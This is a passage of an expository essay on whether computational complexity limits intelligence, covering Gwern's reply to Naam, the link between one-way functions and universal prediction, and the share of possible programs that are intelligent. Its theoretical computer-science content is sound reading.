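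The experimental evidence is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a review of work on categorisation, language and social reasoning, reports several cases in which the polynomial-time version of the thesis fails and the fixed-parameter version succeeds. In one case of social reasoning, the tasks people find difficult don't match those that are hard according to complexity theory.

### Easy inputs and good-enough answers

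The argument against approximation is sound for theories that require good answers on every input. But minds come with no such guarantee, and NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. Satisfiability solvers are the standard example of what remains possible. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) observes that they accept any formula but are feasible only on some. Users can't tell in advance which ones.

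Features other than treewidth can also make inputs easy. In Bayesian inverse planning, a model of how people infer one another's goals, finding the most probable combination of goals is hard in general if the person being watched has many goals at once, but it becomes tractable if one combination is much more probable than the rest. Roughly as people do, an observer of this kind would understand someone who is obviously making tea but struggle to understand someone whose behaviour fits dozens of explanations about equally well.

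Finding a good-enough answer may also take little computation if the mind can tolerate occasional bad ones. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) describes a research programme called resource-rationality, which treats people's systematic errors as a consequence of using limited time, memory and attention well. A neural network is an extreme case, since it does a fixed amount of work for each output, so a hard input leads to a wrong answer rather than a long wait. According to *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025), neither running nor training a generative network involves a combinatorial search, so the main question about tractability is whether the computation finishes in time.

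Finally, a mind can often avoid the hard instance. Warehouse owners paint lines on the floor so that their robots don't have to work out where they are. The post *10 quick takes about AGI* dismisses complexity theory as a practical limit on intelligence. A commenter suggested that the explosion of combinations might still be a soft limit. The reply was that people design engines and computer chips even though trying designs at random would run into the same explosion. Avoidance works less well against an opponent who chooses the instance, such as a cryptographer.

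### Testing "Complexity no Bar to AI"

The essayist Gwern collects many of these replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which argues against the claim that computational complexity will prevent AI from having large effects. The technologist Ramez Naam supported that claim with the example of computational chemistry. Gwern reconstructs the argument for the claim from five premises.

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
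2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

Gwern disputes the first premise, pointing out that the hardness proofs concern exact, worst-case, fully general solutions, which agents rarely need. For example, the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities) is NP-hard, but people have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly and found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

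This example also supports Kwisthout and colleagues. If the distances between cities can be any numbers, no fast method can guarantee a tour within any fixed factor of the shortest unless P = NP. With real distances, a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route, and this restriction makes good approximations possible.

The second premise fails for the same reason. Gwern cites a program that found a plan by solving a satisfiability problem with 1.46 million variables and 141.54 million clauses. When a problem has a helpful structure, the number of variables alone is a poor guide to its difficulty.

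Gwern's reply to the third premise is weaker. Gwern argues that the best agent may handle problems several times as large, because better code and specialised hardware can make a program run thousands of times faster and an agent can acquire more computers. This holds for a program that takes n² steps, since a millionfold increase in computing lets it handle inputs a thousand times as large. For a program that takes 2^n steps, the same increase adds only about 20 to n, and doubling n from 40 to 80 takes about a trillion times as much computing. The third premise is about right for problems that need exponential time.

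The last two premises concern the effects of intelligence, and Gwern's objections to them are strong. Small advantages can accumulate and can decide a contest. By the usual rating formula, the chess program Komodo has an expected score of about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which gives it a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

If P ≠ NP, nobody can build a feasible machine that keeps reasonably accurate probabilities for every network it might be given, whatever approximations it uses. A designer who knows this can look for structure to exploit instead of seeking a method that works for every network. Gwern's conclusion that complexity classes offer little guidance about what agents can do, and at most establish that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent", understates what the theorems rule out.

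### Where the shortcuts come from

The hardness theorems don't support the claim that good approximations are rare, because they would hold whether half of all short programs reasoned excellently about everyday matters or only one in 10^1000 did. They do mean that a good approximation has to suit the structure of its inputs, and that something has to produce that fit.

Finding the right structure can itself be hard. *The Complexity of Bayesian Network Learning* reports that constructing an optimal network from data is NP-hard, even if the network has to be a simple path. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) reports the same for networks of low treewidth, and cites an exact algorithm whose running time for n variables grows as 3^n times a power of n that depends on the treewidth. For 40 variables, 3^n is about 10^19. Replacing a difficult model with an easier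 one that gives nearly the same probabilities is also hard in general. According to *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025), it is NP-hard to find a tractable model that differs from the original by less than ε in the probability of every event, for any ε below 1/4.

These are also worst-case results, so the same replies apply, but they concern the problem of designing a mind rather than running a finished one. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, make this point about resource-rationality and two other theories, one describing the mind as a toolbox of heuristics and the other as a collection of specialised modules. All three theories attribute the design that keeps thinking tractable to evolution. A complete explanation would also have to account for how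 evolution could find such a design in the time it had.

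## Predicting a world run by fast processes, and the link to cryptography

Time-bounded induction is slow because it runs every program within its limits. A cleverer method might make nearly the same predictions without running them all. Suppose we know that the program producing the data is short and fast, but we don't know which program it is. Putnam's argument doesn't rule out a predictor that succeeds here by taking a thousand or a million times as long as the source. If that much time were enough, ideal inference would be feasible in any world whose processes are fast, and step 1 of the argument would matter much less.

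Assuming that the world is run by a fast process is almost certainly not enough to make prediction feasible. A good cipher is a short, fast program whose output no feasible predictor can continue. Nobody has proved that such ciphers exist, but whether they do is nearly the same question as whether a feasible predictor can handle every fast process.

### One-way functions and ciphers

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the classic candidate. A laptop can multiply two 500-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody has published a feasible way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. Formally, a function f is one-way if some program computes f(x) in polynomial time, but every randomised polynomial-time algorithm given only f(x), for a randomly chosen x, has a negligible chance of finding an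 input that f maps to that value. A chance is negligible if, for every fixed power k, it is smaller than 1/nᵏ once the length n of x is large enough.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because it is quick to check whether a proposed input gives the required output. P ≠ NP may not imply that one-way functions exist, because it concerns only the worst case. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes two of the possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo set out in 1995. In Heuristica, P and NP differ, but every NP problem is easy on almost all inputs. In Pessiland, typical inputs can be hard, but there are still no one-way functions. People in Pessiland could generate hard problems, but not together with their answers. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) explains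 that generating both together is possible exactly when one-way functions exist. Private-key encryption and digital signatures also require one-way functions.

A stream cipher stretches a short secret key into a long keystream that looks like coin tosses. The sender combines each bit of the message with a bit of the keystream, and a receiver with the same key can undo this. Suppose the program for the cipher, including a 128-bit key, is 3,000 bits long and prints a million bits. Solomonoff induction would have a total log loss of at most 3,000 bits on the keystream. If the cipher is secure, a feasible predictor can do essentially no better than give each bit a probability of one half, for a total log loss of a million bits. Any feasible method that guessed noticeably more than half of the bits correctly would distinguish the keystream from coin tosses, so the cipher would not be secure.

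### Universal extrapolation

The general result, which Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990, is that universal extrapolation is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Universal extrapolation is possible if some feasible method can extrapolate every program M that turns random bits into a sequence in polynomial time. To extrapolate M, the method takes the beginning of a sequence and produces a random continuation, with nearly the same probabilities as M's own continuations given that beginning. Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions*, describe universal extrapolation as the ability to "reverse sample" the random bits that would lead M to a given output.

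Suppose first that there are no one-way functions. The function that maps M's random bits to the first i bits of its output is easy to compute, so some feasible algorithm can invert it. An ordinary inverter might always return the same unusual input, which would bias the predictions. But Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had shown that, under the same assumption, feasible algorithms can also pick nearly uniformly among all the inputs that produce a given output. The predictor can therefore do Bayesian updating by sampling, without listing the hypotheses. It picks random bits that fit the data so far, runs M on them and uses the next bit of M's output as its prediction. If 70% of the random inputs that fit the data lead to a 1, it outputs a 1 about 70% of the time.

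Now suppose that one-way functions do exist. Then there is a secure stream cipher, and M can be the program that picks a random key and prints the keystream. A long stretch of output usually leaves very little uncertainty about the key, so it determines nearly everything that follows. An extrapolator that had seen this stretch would usually produce the correct next 100 bits, whereas on real coin tosses it would succeed with probability 2^-100. Comparing its continuation with the actual one would therefore distinguish the keystream from coin tosses, which contradicts the cipher's security.

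The theorem assumes that the predictor knows M, but M can be a universal computer that runs a random program for t steps. Extrapolating this M amounts to Solomonoff induction with a time limit. If one-way functions did not exist, this induction would therefore be feasible on average over sequences drawn from the prior. But a predictor that succeeds on average can still fail completely on a particular source. Any given 30-bit program comes up about once in a billion draws, so a predictor that fails on one sequence in a million could fail on everything that program produces.

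### Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity

The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Unlike Levin complexity, it sets the time limit in advance and counts only length. The million-bit keystream has a K^t of at most 3,000 if t is long enough for the cipher to run. Almost every other million-bit string has a K^t of about a million. An algorithm that could compute K^t for every string would therefore break the cipher.

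Liu and Pass proved a much tighter connection, that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. This means there is a fixed polynomial p such that every feasible randomised algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, for all large n. The result holds for any polynomial time limit t of at least (1 + ε)n steps, for any constant ε > 0.

This is a surprisingly weak kind of hardness. An algorithm that ignores the string and always answers n is within 20 bits of the truth for all but about one string in a million, because few strings are compressible. Liu and Pass show that any feasible algorithm that does even slightly better could be used to break one-way functions.

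One direction of their proof uses a function that takes a number L and a program, runs the first L bits of the program for t steps, and returns L and the output. Anyone who can invert this function can usually find the shortest program for a string by trying L = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inversion succeeds. So if K^t is hard to compute, the function must be hard to invert.

The other direction is harder because an algorithm that is right about most strings might still be wrong about every keystream, since 128-bit keys produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 million-bit strings. Liu and Pass therefore construct a generator whose output is only slightly longer than its random input and keeps almost all of the input's randomness. Its outputs make up a large enough share of all strings that an algorithm with few errors must be right about many of them, and can then distinguish them from random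 strings.

### Five learning tasks

Other kinds of learning might still be feasible when extrapolation is not. Goldberg and colleagues compare five tasks, which they call "learning paradises", from the hardest to the easiest. In each, a fast process produces the data, and a rule is any circuit of limited size that gives each input a label of 0 or 1.

| Task | What the learner receives | What it must produce |
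|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | The beginning of a sequence from an unknown source | A continuation with nearly the right probabilities |
| Distribution learning | Independent samples from an unknown source | A program that generates similar samples |
| Agnostic learning | Labelled examples that may follow no rule | A rule nearly as accurate as the best one of limited size |
| PAC learning with queries | Examples labelled by an unknown rule, and labels for any inputs it chooses | A rule that is right about most new inputs |
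| Heuristic learning | Examples labelled by a rule that a fast process chose at random | Guesses slightly better than chance, on average |

An efficient algorithm for any of these tasks yields one for the next task down. For instance, a learner that can extrapolate sequences can also learn a distribution, because independent samples from the distribution form a sequence. After enough samples, the learner's continuation is a new sample drawn with nearly the right probabilities.

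If one-way functions exist, even the last task is infeasible. Cryptographers can use a one-way function to construct a pseudorandom function, a rule with a secret key that assigns a label to each input. No feasible observer can distinguish these labels from independent coin tosses. Suppose a feasible learner saw some examples and then guessed 51% of new labels correctly. No learner can expect to beat 50% on new inputs when the labels are coin tosses, so testing this learner on enough new inputs would distinguish the pseudorandom function's labels from coin tosses, which no feasible observer can do.

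These results apply to rules of any form, as long as a circuit of limited size can compute them. Narrower classes can be easy to learn. For example, some rules multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a cut-off. A learner can use linear programming to find a suitable rule of this type from examples in polynomial time. Goldberg and colleagues see no contradiction between these results and the success of machine learning, because nobody has shown that the methods in use meet guarantees this general or that they break standard ciphers.

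### Solomonoff induction with a time limit

Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima have studied what a learner could do without the cryptographic barrier. In 2021 they proved that agnostic learning is feasible for data from fast processes if NP problems are easy on average, as they are in Heuristica. Goldberg and colleagues also present a 2026 theorem about extrapolation. It assumes that a fast randomised algorithm can estimate K^t for every string, and that each estimate lies between the string's ordinary Kolmogorov complexity and about log n above K^t. A predictor can then extrapolate, in time polynomial in s and t, every unknown source of s bits that runs within t steps.

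The direct approach looks for continuations of the whole history under a time-bounded prior. Its running time can be exponential in the history's computational depth, which is roughly the number of extra bits a description needs when its running time is limited. For some sources of s bits, the depth is proportional to s, so the method would save very little time over running every program.

The new method divides the history into blocks. Candidate programs can read all the earlier blocks and need to reproduce only the beginning of the current one. The depth of the whole history is still at most about s, but it is now spread across the blocks. If a source of 1,000 bits has produced 1,000 blocks, each block accounts for about one bit of depth on average, plus a term of order log t. A running time exponential in such a small number is only polynomial. Each block also adds a prediction loss of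 order log t, so the blocks must be long enough to keep the loss per item small.

Under the bound that Hirahara and Nanashima proved, the feasible version needs far more data. Suppose we want predictions within ε of the true probabilities on all but a fraction δ of occasions. Without a time limit, Solomonoff induction needs about s/(ε²δ) items. The bound for the feasible version is about n²s/(ε⁶δ⁵) items of n bits each. For single-bit items, a source of 1,000 bits and ε = δ = 0.1, the two figures are about a million and about 10^14, ignoring constants and logarithms. Whether a feasible method can match the smaller figure is an open problem.

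The theorem's assumption is also stronger than the absence of one-way functions, which only makes K^t easy to compute on most strings. It isn't yet clear exactly how each of the five tasks relates to the standard assumptions of cryptography.

### Learning to label data that nobody can predict

A learner that only has to label data correctly may not need to predict the data. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of T rounds. In each round, the learner sees an input, guesses its label (0 or 1) and then learns the true label. The inputs can depend on one another in any way, provided that some program could generate the whole sequence in polynomial time. The main result is that, for every such process, the same algorithm's share of wrong guesses falls towards zero as T grows. The algorithm is given no information about the process in advance except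 a limit on the process's running time.

The result requires a fixed rule to determine the labels, and this rule must come from a class that the learner knows and that has a limited VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For the class of cut-offs, which label a number 1 if it lies above some point, the VC dimension is 1. A cut-off can give a single number either label, but it can't label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger one 0. The learner also needs an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that takes labelled examples and finds a rule in the class that fits them. The running time grows roughly as T^d, where T is the number of rounds and d is the VC dimension. With a thousand rounds, T^d is 1,000 for d = 1 and 10^30 for d = 10.

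The algorithm first generates practice data from a universal simulator, which runs random programs with a time limit and therefore imitates every fast process some of the time. It then lists every way that rules from the class could label the practice inputs and constructs a candidate rule for each. During the game, it guesses with a candidate chosen at random and lowers the weight of every candidate that makes a mistake. It never tries to predict future inputs.

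For example, the inputs might be numbers between 0 and 1 taken from a keystream, with a true rule that labels each number by whether it is above 0.37. No feasible method can predict the next number, but the numbers are spread out as if they were random, so after a thousand examples even a simple learner locates the cut-off to within about a thousandth and labels nearly everything correctly.

Less convenient processes make the guarantee extremely weak. For a simulator that the learner samples N times, Voitovych and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the expected number of mistakes is at most

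d log T + dT/N + dD + DT / log(1 + N/T)

where D measures how far the simulator's probabilities are from those of the true process. For the universal simulator, D is at most roughly the length of the shortest fast program for the process. With N = T², the last term divided by T is D/log T, which shrinks very slowly. For a process with a program of only 20 bits, and ignoring constants, the bound on the error rate doesn't fall below 10% until T reaches 2^200, or about 10^60 examples.

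A cipher shows why no feasible algorithm could have a much better guarantee for all fast processes. Suppose the true rule is a cut-off whose binary digits are a keystream. The first input is 1/2, the second is the midpoint of whichever half contains the cut-off, the third is the midpoint of whichever quarter contains it, and so on. Each label then reveals exactly one new digit of the cut-off, so predicting the labels means predicting the keystream. This process is fast, its program is short and the class of cut-off rules has a VC dimension of 1, but a feasible learner gets about half the labels wrong until it has had time to try every key, which takes about 2^k steps for a k-bit key. The bound also guarantees almost nothing until log T is larger than k.

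Two of the conditions are unavoidable for learners that can only generate complete practice sequences. If the true rule may lie outside the class, such a learner can make more mistakes than the best rule in the class by a number proportional to T, even for cut-offs and with a perfect simulator. For some classes, the learner needs a number of samples or oracle calls that is exponential in d.

A simulator that could continue a given history would remove both limits. The learner could then run in polynomial time even if the true rule were outside the class, and it would make on the order of √(dT(1 + D)) excess mistakes. But continuing a given history under the universal simulator is a form of universal extrapolation, so it is infeasible if one-way functions exist.

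### Does nature resemble a cipher?

Voitovych and colleagues appeal to the extended Church–Turing thesis, the widely held belief that nature's processes follow simple, efficient mechanisms. The thesis alone doesn't imply that the world is predictable, because a cipher is also simple and efficient. A cipher is hard to predict because its designer chose a mechanism whose output conceals its internal state.

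Many models of physical systems hide much less. In a linear dynamical system, the next state is a fixed matrix multiplied by the current state, plus random noise. Glauber dynamics is a model from statistical physics in which the parts of a system, such as the atoms in a magnet, change one at a time with probabilities that depend on their neighbours. An observer who sees the whole state can simulate either system forward from any point. Voitovych and colleagues use this to get polynomial-time learners for both, given an oracle that finds the best-fitting rule. For stable linear systems, the learner doesn't need to be given the matrix, and the guarantee holds even if the effect of the starting state takes arbitrarily long to fade. They also mention large language models, the programs behind chatbots, as evidence that people can build accurate simulators of complex sequences such as text. These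 models continue a given text, which is the operation that is infeasible for fast processes in general.

Natural processes may still have cipher-like parts. The result of a roulette spin depends on details of the wheel and ball that ordinary observers can't measure, and a gas thoroughly scrambles information about its past. A predictor that treats such things as random still gets the frequencies right, but it loses the extra accuracy that the ideal predictor would get from the hidden mechanism. On real coin tosses there is no extra accuracy to gain, so a predictor that assigns heads a 50% probability every time does as well as the ideal.

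The cryptographic barrier also depends on which computers are feasible. Liu and Pass note that a quantum computer could break many of the classic candidates for one-way functions, including the one based on factoring. Currently, the clearest examples of unpredictable fast processes are those that people designed to be unpredictable, such as encrypted internet traffic.

### Ciphers and the ranking of agents

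In the comments on *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a reader objected to existing measures of intelligence, using stream ciphers as an example. A stream cipher's output has very low Levin complexity, so a measure based on Kolmogorov or Levin complexity implies that a smart AI should predict it easily, but if one-way functions exist, no AI ever will. The reader suggested that the theory of general intelligence may have failed to produce practical algorithms because it classes some very hard problems as easy.

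The post's author replied that intelligence is relative. If nobody can answer an exam question within its time limit, everyone gets zero for it and the ranking stays the same. The reader answered that the problem lies in guarantees of performance. If intractable problems carry significant weight in a theory, any agent that guarantees a certain quality of solution across all of them will need impractical resources. The reader said we could either conclude that nobody can build a practical general intelligence, barring a freak accident that embeds the right information about our world, or look for a better theory that removes or penalises the intractable problems. The author replied that the post's argument relied on continuous scores, not guarantees.

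The exam analogy works as long as no candidate already has the key. If a measure averages over random 128-bit keys, a program with one of them built in gains almost nothing. But a measure that favours simple environments gives extra weight to simple keys, such as a row of 128 zeros, and a program with a list of these would rank higher without being any more intelligent in the ordinary sense. Extra computing power helps little, because searching for a key takes exponential time.

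Solomonoff induction never does more than 3,000 bits worse than the program that contains the key, and no feasible predictor has the same guarantee. Looking for a feasible program that does nearly as well as the best fast program on every fast source is therefore pointless. A program can still score well on average over a stated range of problems, and this is a more useful standard for deciding which programs count as intelligent.

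## What share of possible programs is intelligent

Step 3 of the argument is that good approximations to ideal inference make up a small share of all possible programs. The density of intelligent programs is the share that reaches a stated level of performance within a stated time. Its value depends on the range of problems, the required performance, the time limit and how programs are weighted against one another, so a claim that intelligence is rare needs to specify all four.

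### Three measures

There are infinitely many programs, so we can't give them all equal probability. We can give equal probability to all strings of a single length, N bits. The density is then the number of those strings that pass the test for intelligence, divided by 2^N. In an ordinary programming language, nearly all of these strings fail simply because random characters almost never form a valid program.

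Alternatively, we can use the coin-toss weights of Solomonoff's prior, which gives a program of L bits weight 2^(−L). This covers every length at once and favours short programs. Like the uniform measure, it depends on the language. If we designed a language in which a first bit of 1 means "run this particular intelligent program", at least half of all programs would be intelligent. The share of intelligent programs is therefore informative only if nobody chose the language with an intelligent program in mind.

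A third measure applies to neural networks. A network is a fixed formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The measure is the share of the volume of possible weight settings that performs well, or equivalently the chance that weights drawn at random from that volume do. Take a network with two weights that has to sort points on a map by which side of a straight line through the centre they lie on. The weights determine the direction of the line. If the points lie evenly in all directions, a line that is 18 degrees off puts 10% of them on the wrong side. Random weights come within 18 degrees of the right direction a tenth of the time, so a tenth of the volume reaches 90% accuracy. Researchers have measured such volumes for much larger networks. The measure assumes that the formula has already been chosen, so it does not reflect how rare useful formulas are.

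### Essential bits

Suppose an N-bit program works whenever k particular bits have the right values, whatever the other N − k bits are. This happens, for example, if the k-th bit completes an instruction to stop reading. There are 2^(N−k) ways to fill in the rest, so the density is at least

2^(N−k) / 2^N = 2^(−k)

The total length N cancels, so a design with 100 essential bits is just as common among strings of a billion bits as among strings of a thousand. The chance of getting the right first k bits by tossing a fair coin is also 2^(−k).

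The density is at least about one in 10^30 for k = 100, but the guaranteed minimum falls to about one in 10^301,030 for k = 1,000,000. As with the 415-byte file, odds this small are ordinary for programs, since a million bits is only 125 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph.

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, measured a density of this kind directly. Their programs are sequences of simple mathematical operations in three parts, which set up the memory, make predictions and learn from the correct answers. They generated programs at random and counted how many beat a hand-written method at linear regression (predicting a number that is a weighted sum of other numbers). About one in 10^7 did, or roughly 23 essential bits. For some equally trivial tasks the figure was as low as one in 10^12, or about 40 bits. They had made the search easier by allowing only the necessary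 operations and fixing the program's length to match a known solution, so the density in their full language must be much lower. Random sampling found nothing when they tried it on data that didn't follow a straight-line rule.

The formula gives a lower limit on the density because other designs may also work. If a design has 1,000 relevant bits but 2^900 of their settings are equally good, the density is 2^(−100). So finding a working program with a million essential bits doesn't prove that intelligence is rare, because shorter designs or a great many variants may also work.

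*Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements* (Levin, 2014) shows that, under one natural measure, complicated designs that are each rare are also rare together, even if there are a vast number of them. The measure is the probability that a random program outputs a given design x, which is about 2^(−K(x)), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. Levin proved that the total probability of a set of designs is close to that of its simplest member, unless the set carries a lot of information about the halting problem, the uncomputable question of which programs stop. He argues that no natural or artificial process could generate such a set. If the simplest intelligent design has a complexity of 10,000 bits, the density of all intelligent designs together is roughly 2^(−10,000).

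Under this measure, intelligence can't be much rarer than an exact statement of what we want, because "the first program in alphabetical order that passes this test" completely describes an intelligent program, provided that the test is precise and some program passes it. If the test, with its time limit, takes 5,000 bits to write down, the simplest intelligent design can't have a complexity much above 5,000 bits. But the short program that writes the design may have to search an astronomical number of candidates. If we also limit the time this program can take, Levin's theorem may fail. He notes that time-limited versions of such results often run into the difficulty of inverting one-way functions.

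### Shannon's counting argument

In 1949 Claude Shannon used a counting argument to prove that most functions have no efficient circuit. This result does not by itself prove that fast intelligent programs are rare.

Take functions that turn 20 yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations of inputs. A function can give either answer to each, so there are 2^1,048,576 functions. Now count the circuits. A gate combines two signals, and there are 16 ways to do that. Each of its two signals comes from one of the 20 inputs or from another gate, so the number of different circuits with s gates is at most

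(16 × (s + 20)²)^s

For s = 30,000, this is about 2^1,012,000. Even if every circuit of this size computed a different function, together they would compute fewer than one in 2^36,000 of the functions of 20 inputs. Nearly all such functions therefore need more than 30,000 gates, although many useful ones, such as checking whether most of the inputs are "yes", need only about a hundred.

The argument shows that functions with fast circuits are rare among all functions. Step 3 requires intelligent programs to be rare among programs that run fast enough. The count is irrelevant to that claim because it doesn't distinguish intelligent circuits from useless ones. Almost all the functions that need enormous circuits are patternless tables of answers. A random draw of 30,000-gate circuits will never produce one that computes such a function, and there is no reason to think that a mind would need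 to compute one.

Counting also doesn't identify any particular hard function. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, recalls that Andrei Kolmogorov asked about fifty years earlier whether circuits whose size grows linearly with the input can replace every polynomial-time algorithm. The question was still open when Levin wrote. Although almost every function needs a huge circuit, nobody had proved that any polynomial-time problem needs circuits that grow faster than linearly.

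### From intractability to rarity

Without a time limit, general prediction isn't especially rare. At 40 characters a line, the 100-line learners that Salamon and colleagues describe come to 32,000 bits, so they are no rarer than any other particular script of that length, and a more compact language would need fewer bits. AIXItl and Levin search are also short, and the common programs in this case are the intractable ones.

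A realistic time limit excludes all of these programs, so the density depends on the length of the shortest program that is both fast and capable. If there is a short, fast and general heuristic with, say, 5,000 essential bits, the density is at least 2^(−5,000). If every fast program that passes has to be a large collection of special tricks, k might be in the billions. The intractability of ideal inference is compatible with both cases, because it only rules out programs that perform the ideal calculation. Nobody has proved or disproved that such a short heuristic exists.

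Short, fast programs can learn at a modest level. Starting from empty programs, an evolutionary search by Real and colleagues produced a 14-instruction program that contains a two-layer neural network and the procedure for training it. Even at 30 bits per instruction, that is 420 bits. A hand-written network of the same general kind learned to sort small photographs into two classes with about 82% accuracy. This is far from intelligence in the ordinary sense, but it suggests that a learning program can be very short when the rest of what it needs comes from data.

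Insects solve hard problems efficiently, but evolution prepared them for those problems over countless generations. Levin suspects that people have something much more powerful, because human brains evolved for "jumping in trees" and yet people proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He concludes that people must have quite efficient and universal guessing methods built in.

The usual objection to universal methods is that their constant factors are enormous. In Levin search, each extra bit of program length doubles the search time, so a language that made programs 20 bits longer than necessary would make the search about a million times slower. For the search to be practical, the programs for useful ideas would have to be extremely short in the brain's own language. Levin thinks this is plausible because people largely agree about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, though he calls it just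 a feeling.

He turns the question about constants into a mathematical one about colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Every other problem of this kind reduces to this one. He asks whether every algorithm for it can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of networks, or whether there is a perfect algorithm that can't be sped up in this way. The answer is unknown. A perfect algorithm might still take exponential time on hard networks, but it would show that universal search needn't have a huge overhead.

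Intuition is unreliable here. According to Levin, Kolmogorov once challenged his seminar over the common belief that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method, though people had multiplied for thousands of years without noticing that one was possible. For two million-digit numbers, his method needs about 3 billion single-digit multiplications instead of a trillion, and later methods are faster still.

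### Why powerful predictors must be complex

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves a theorem that seems to support step 3 even when time is unlimited. In the paper, a predictor reads the beginning of an infinite sequence of bits and guesses the next one. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. There is no limit on how much time or data it can use, but it must always finish and give an answer. The theorem is that a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself have a Kolmogorov complexity of at least about n bits. The proof takes three steps.

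1. As in Putnam's argument, a program that runs a predictor p and always outputs the opposite of its guess generates a sequence that p never learns.
2. Apart from p, this program contains only a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is at most a constant number of bits, c, more complex than p.
3. If p learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits, then the shortest program for this sequence must be longer than n bits. The complexity of p is therefore more than n − c.

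The limit is nearly exact. Suppose a predictor has built into it the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever rather than getting stuck. It can run all the programs in parallel until that many have printed enough bits, then predict using one that matches the data. After enough data, the programs that got stuck no longer interfere. For n = 1,000, the number takes at most about 1,021 bits to write down, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length. So the shortest predictor that learns everything up to 1,000 bits has a coin-toss weight of around 2^(−1,000), or one in 10^301, give or take a factor that depends on the language. The forum post *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a similar limit on the halting problem, where a program that solves it for all machines up to a certain size must be about that complex itself.

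Legg also proved that if a consistent formal system can express the claim that a program learns everything up to n bits, it can't prove that claim for any particular program once n passes a limit that depends on the system. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs and output the first predictor proved to learn everything up to n bits. That predictor would then have a very short description, which contradicts the theorem. For reasonable choices of formal system and computer, Legg puts the limit at around 1,000 bits. He concludes that the development of very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental.

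In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) presents results of this kind as fundamental constraints on any attempt to build very general AI. They are weaker evidence that intelligence is rare than they seem, because the difficulty comes entirely from sequences that take an extraordinarily long time to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program can compute the n-th bit within 2^n steps for all sufficiently large n. After seeing n bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts the next bit using the first one that agrees with the data. By the hundredth bit this takes about 10^61 steps, which is impractical, but the predictor's length is fixed however complex the sequences are.

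The proof of the theorem also works if we take computation time into account, because reversing a guess takes almost no time. A predictor that has to learn every source that runs about as fast as it does must be roughly as complex as those sources, but a predictor with exponentially more time than the sources can be short. Legg acknowledges that the analysis is much harder when both the sources and the predictor have realistic limits. The existence of secure ciphers also matters in that case.

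The theorem also concerns predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity, and nobody has shown that a mind needs to do this. Many simple predictors learn sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, a program of a few lines can predict a sequence by checking whether it repeats. If the sequence is a random string of a million bits repeated forever, the program makes mistakes during the first million bits and stops soon afterwards. A short predictor can therefore be very useful in a world full of such regularities.

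### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready (1997) imply that all learning methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. For example, three yes-or-no inputs have eight combinations, and there are 256 rules that label each combination yes or no. If a learner has seen the correct labels for seven combinations, exactly two rules fit what it has seen. They give the eighth combination different labels, so any guess is right for one rule and wrong for the other. The same pairing works for any number of inputs, so across all the rules, every learner averages exactly 50% on combinations it hasn't seen.

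This makes density meaningless for that range of problems. If the pass mark is 50%, every program that gives an answer passes, and if it is 51%, none does. Density is useful only if we give some problems more weight than others. With enough weight on simple rules, a learner that prefers simple explanations scores above 50% on new cases, and one that prefers complicated explanations scores below 50%.

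Sterkenburg describes the general lesson as the need for restrictive assumptions, or inductive biases, which succeed in some circumstances and fail in others. He adds that the exact result depends on how we define the learning problem and success, and that sufficiently weak definitions do allow a free lunch. Salamon and colleagues conclude that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must share some regularity it can exploit. A program's intelligence depends partly on how well it suits its surroundings, so a program that is brilliant in one universe might be useless in another.

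Some researchers use the theorems to argue that no intelligence is really general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, LeCun and his co-authors argue in a paper that human brains cover only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had answered similar arguments by saying that people were confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are extremely general.

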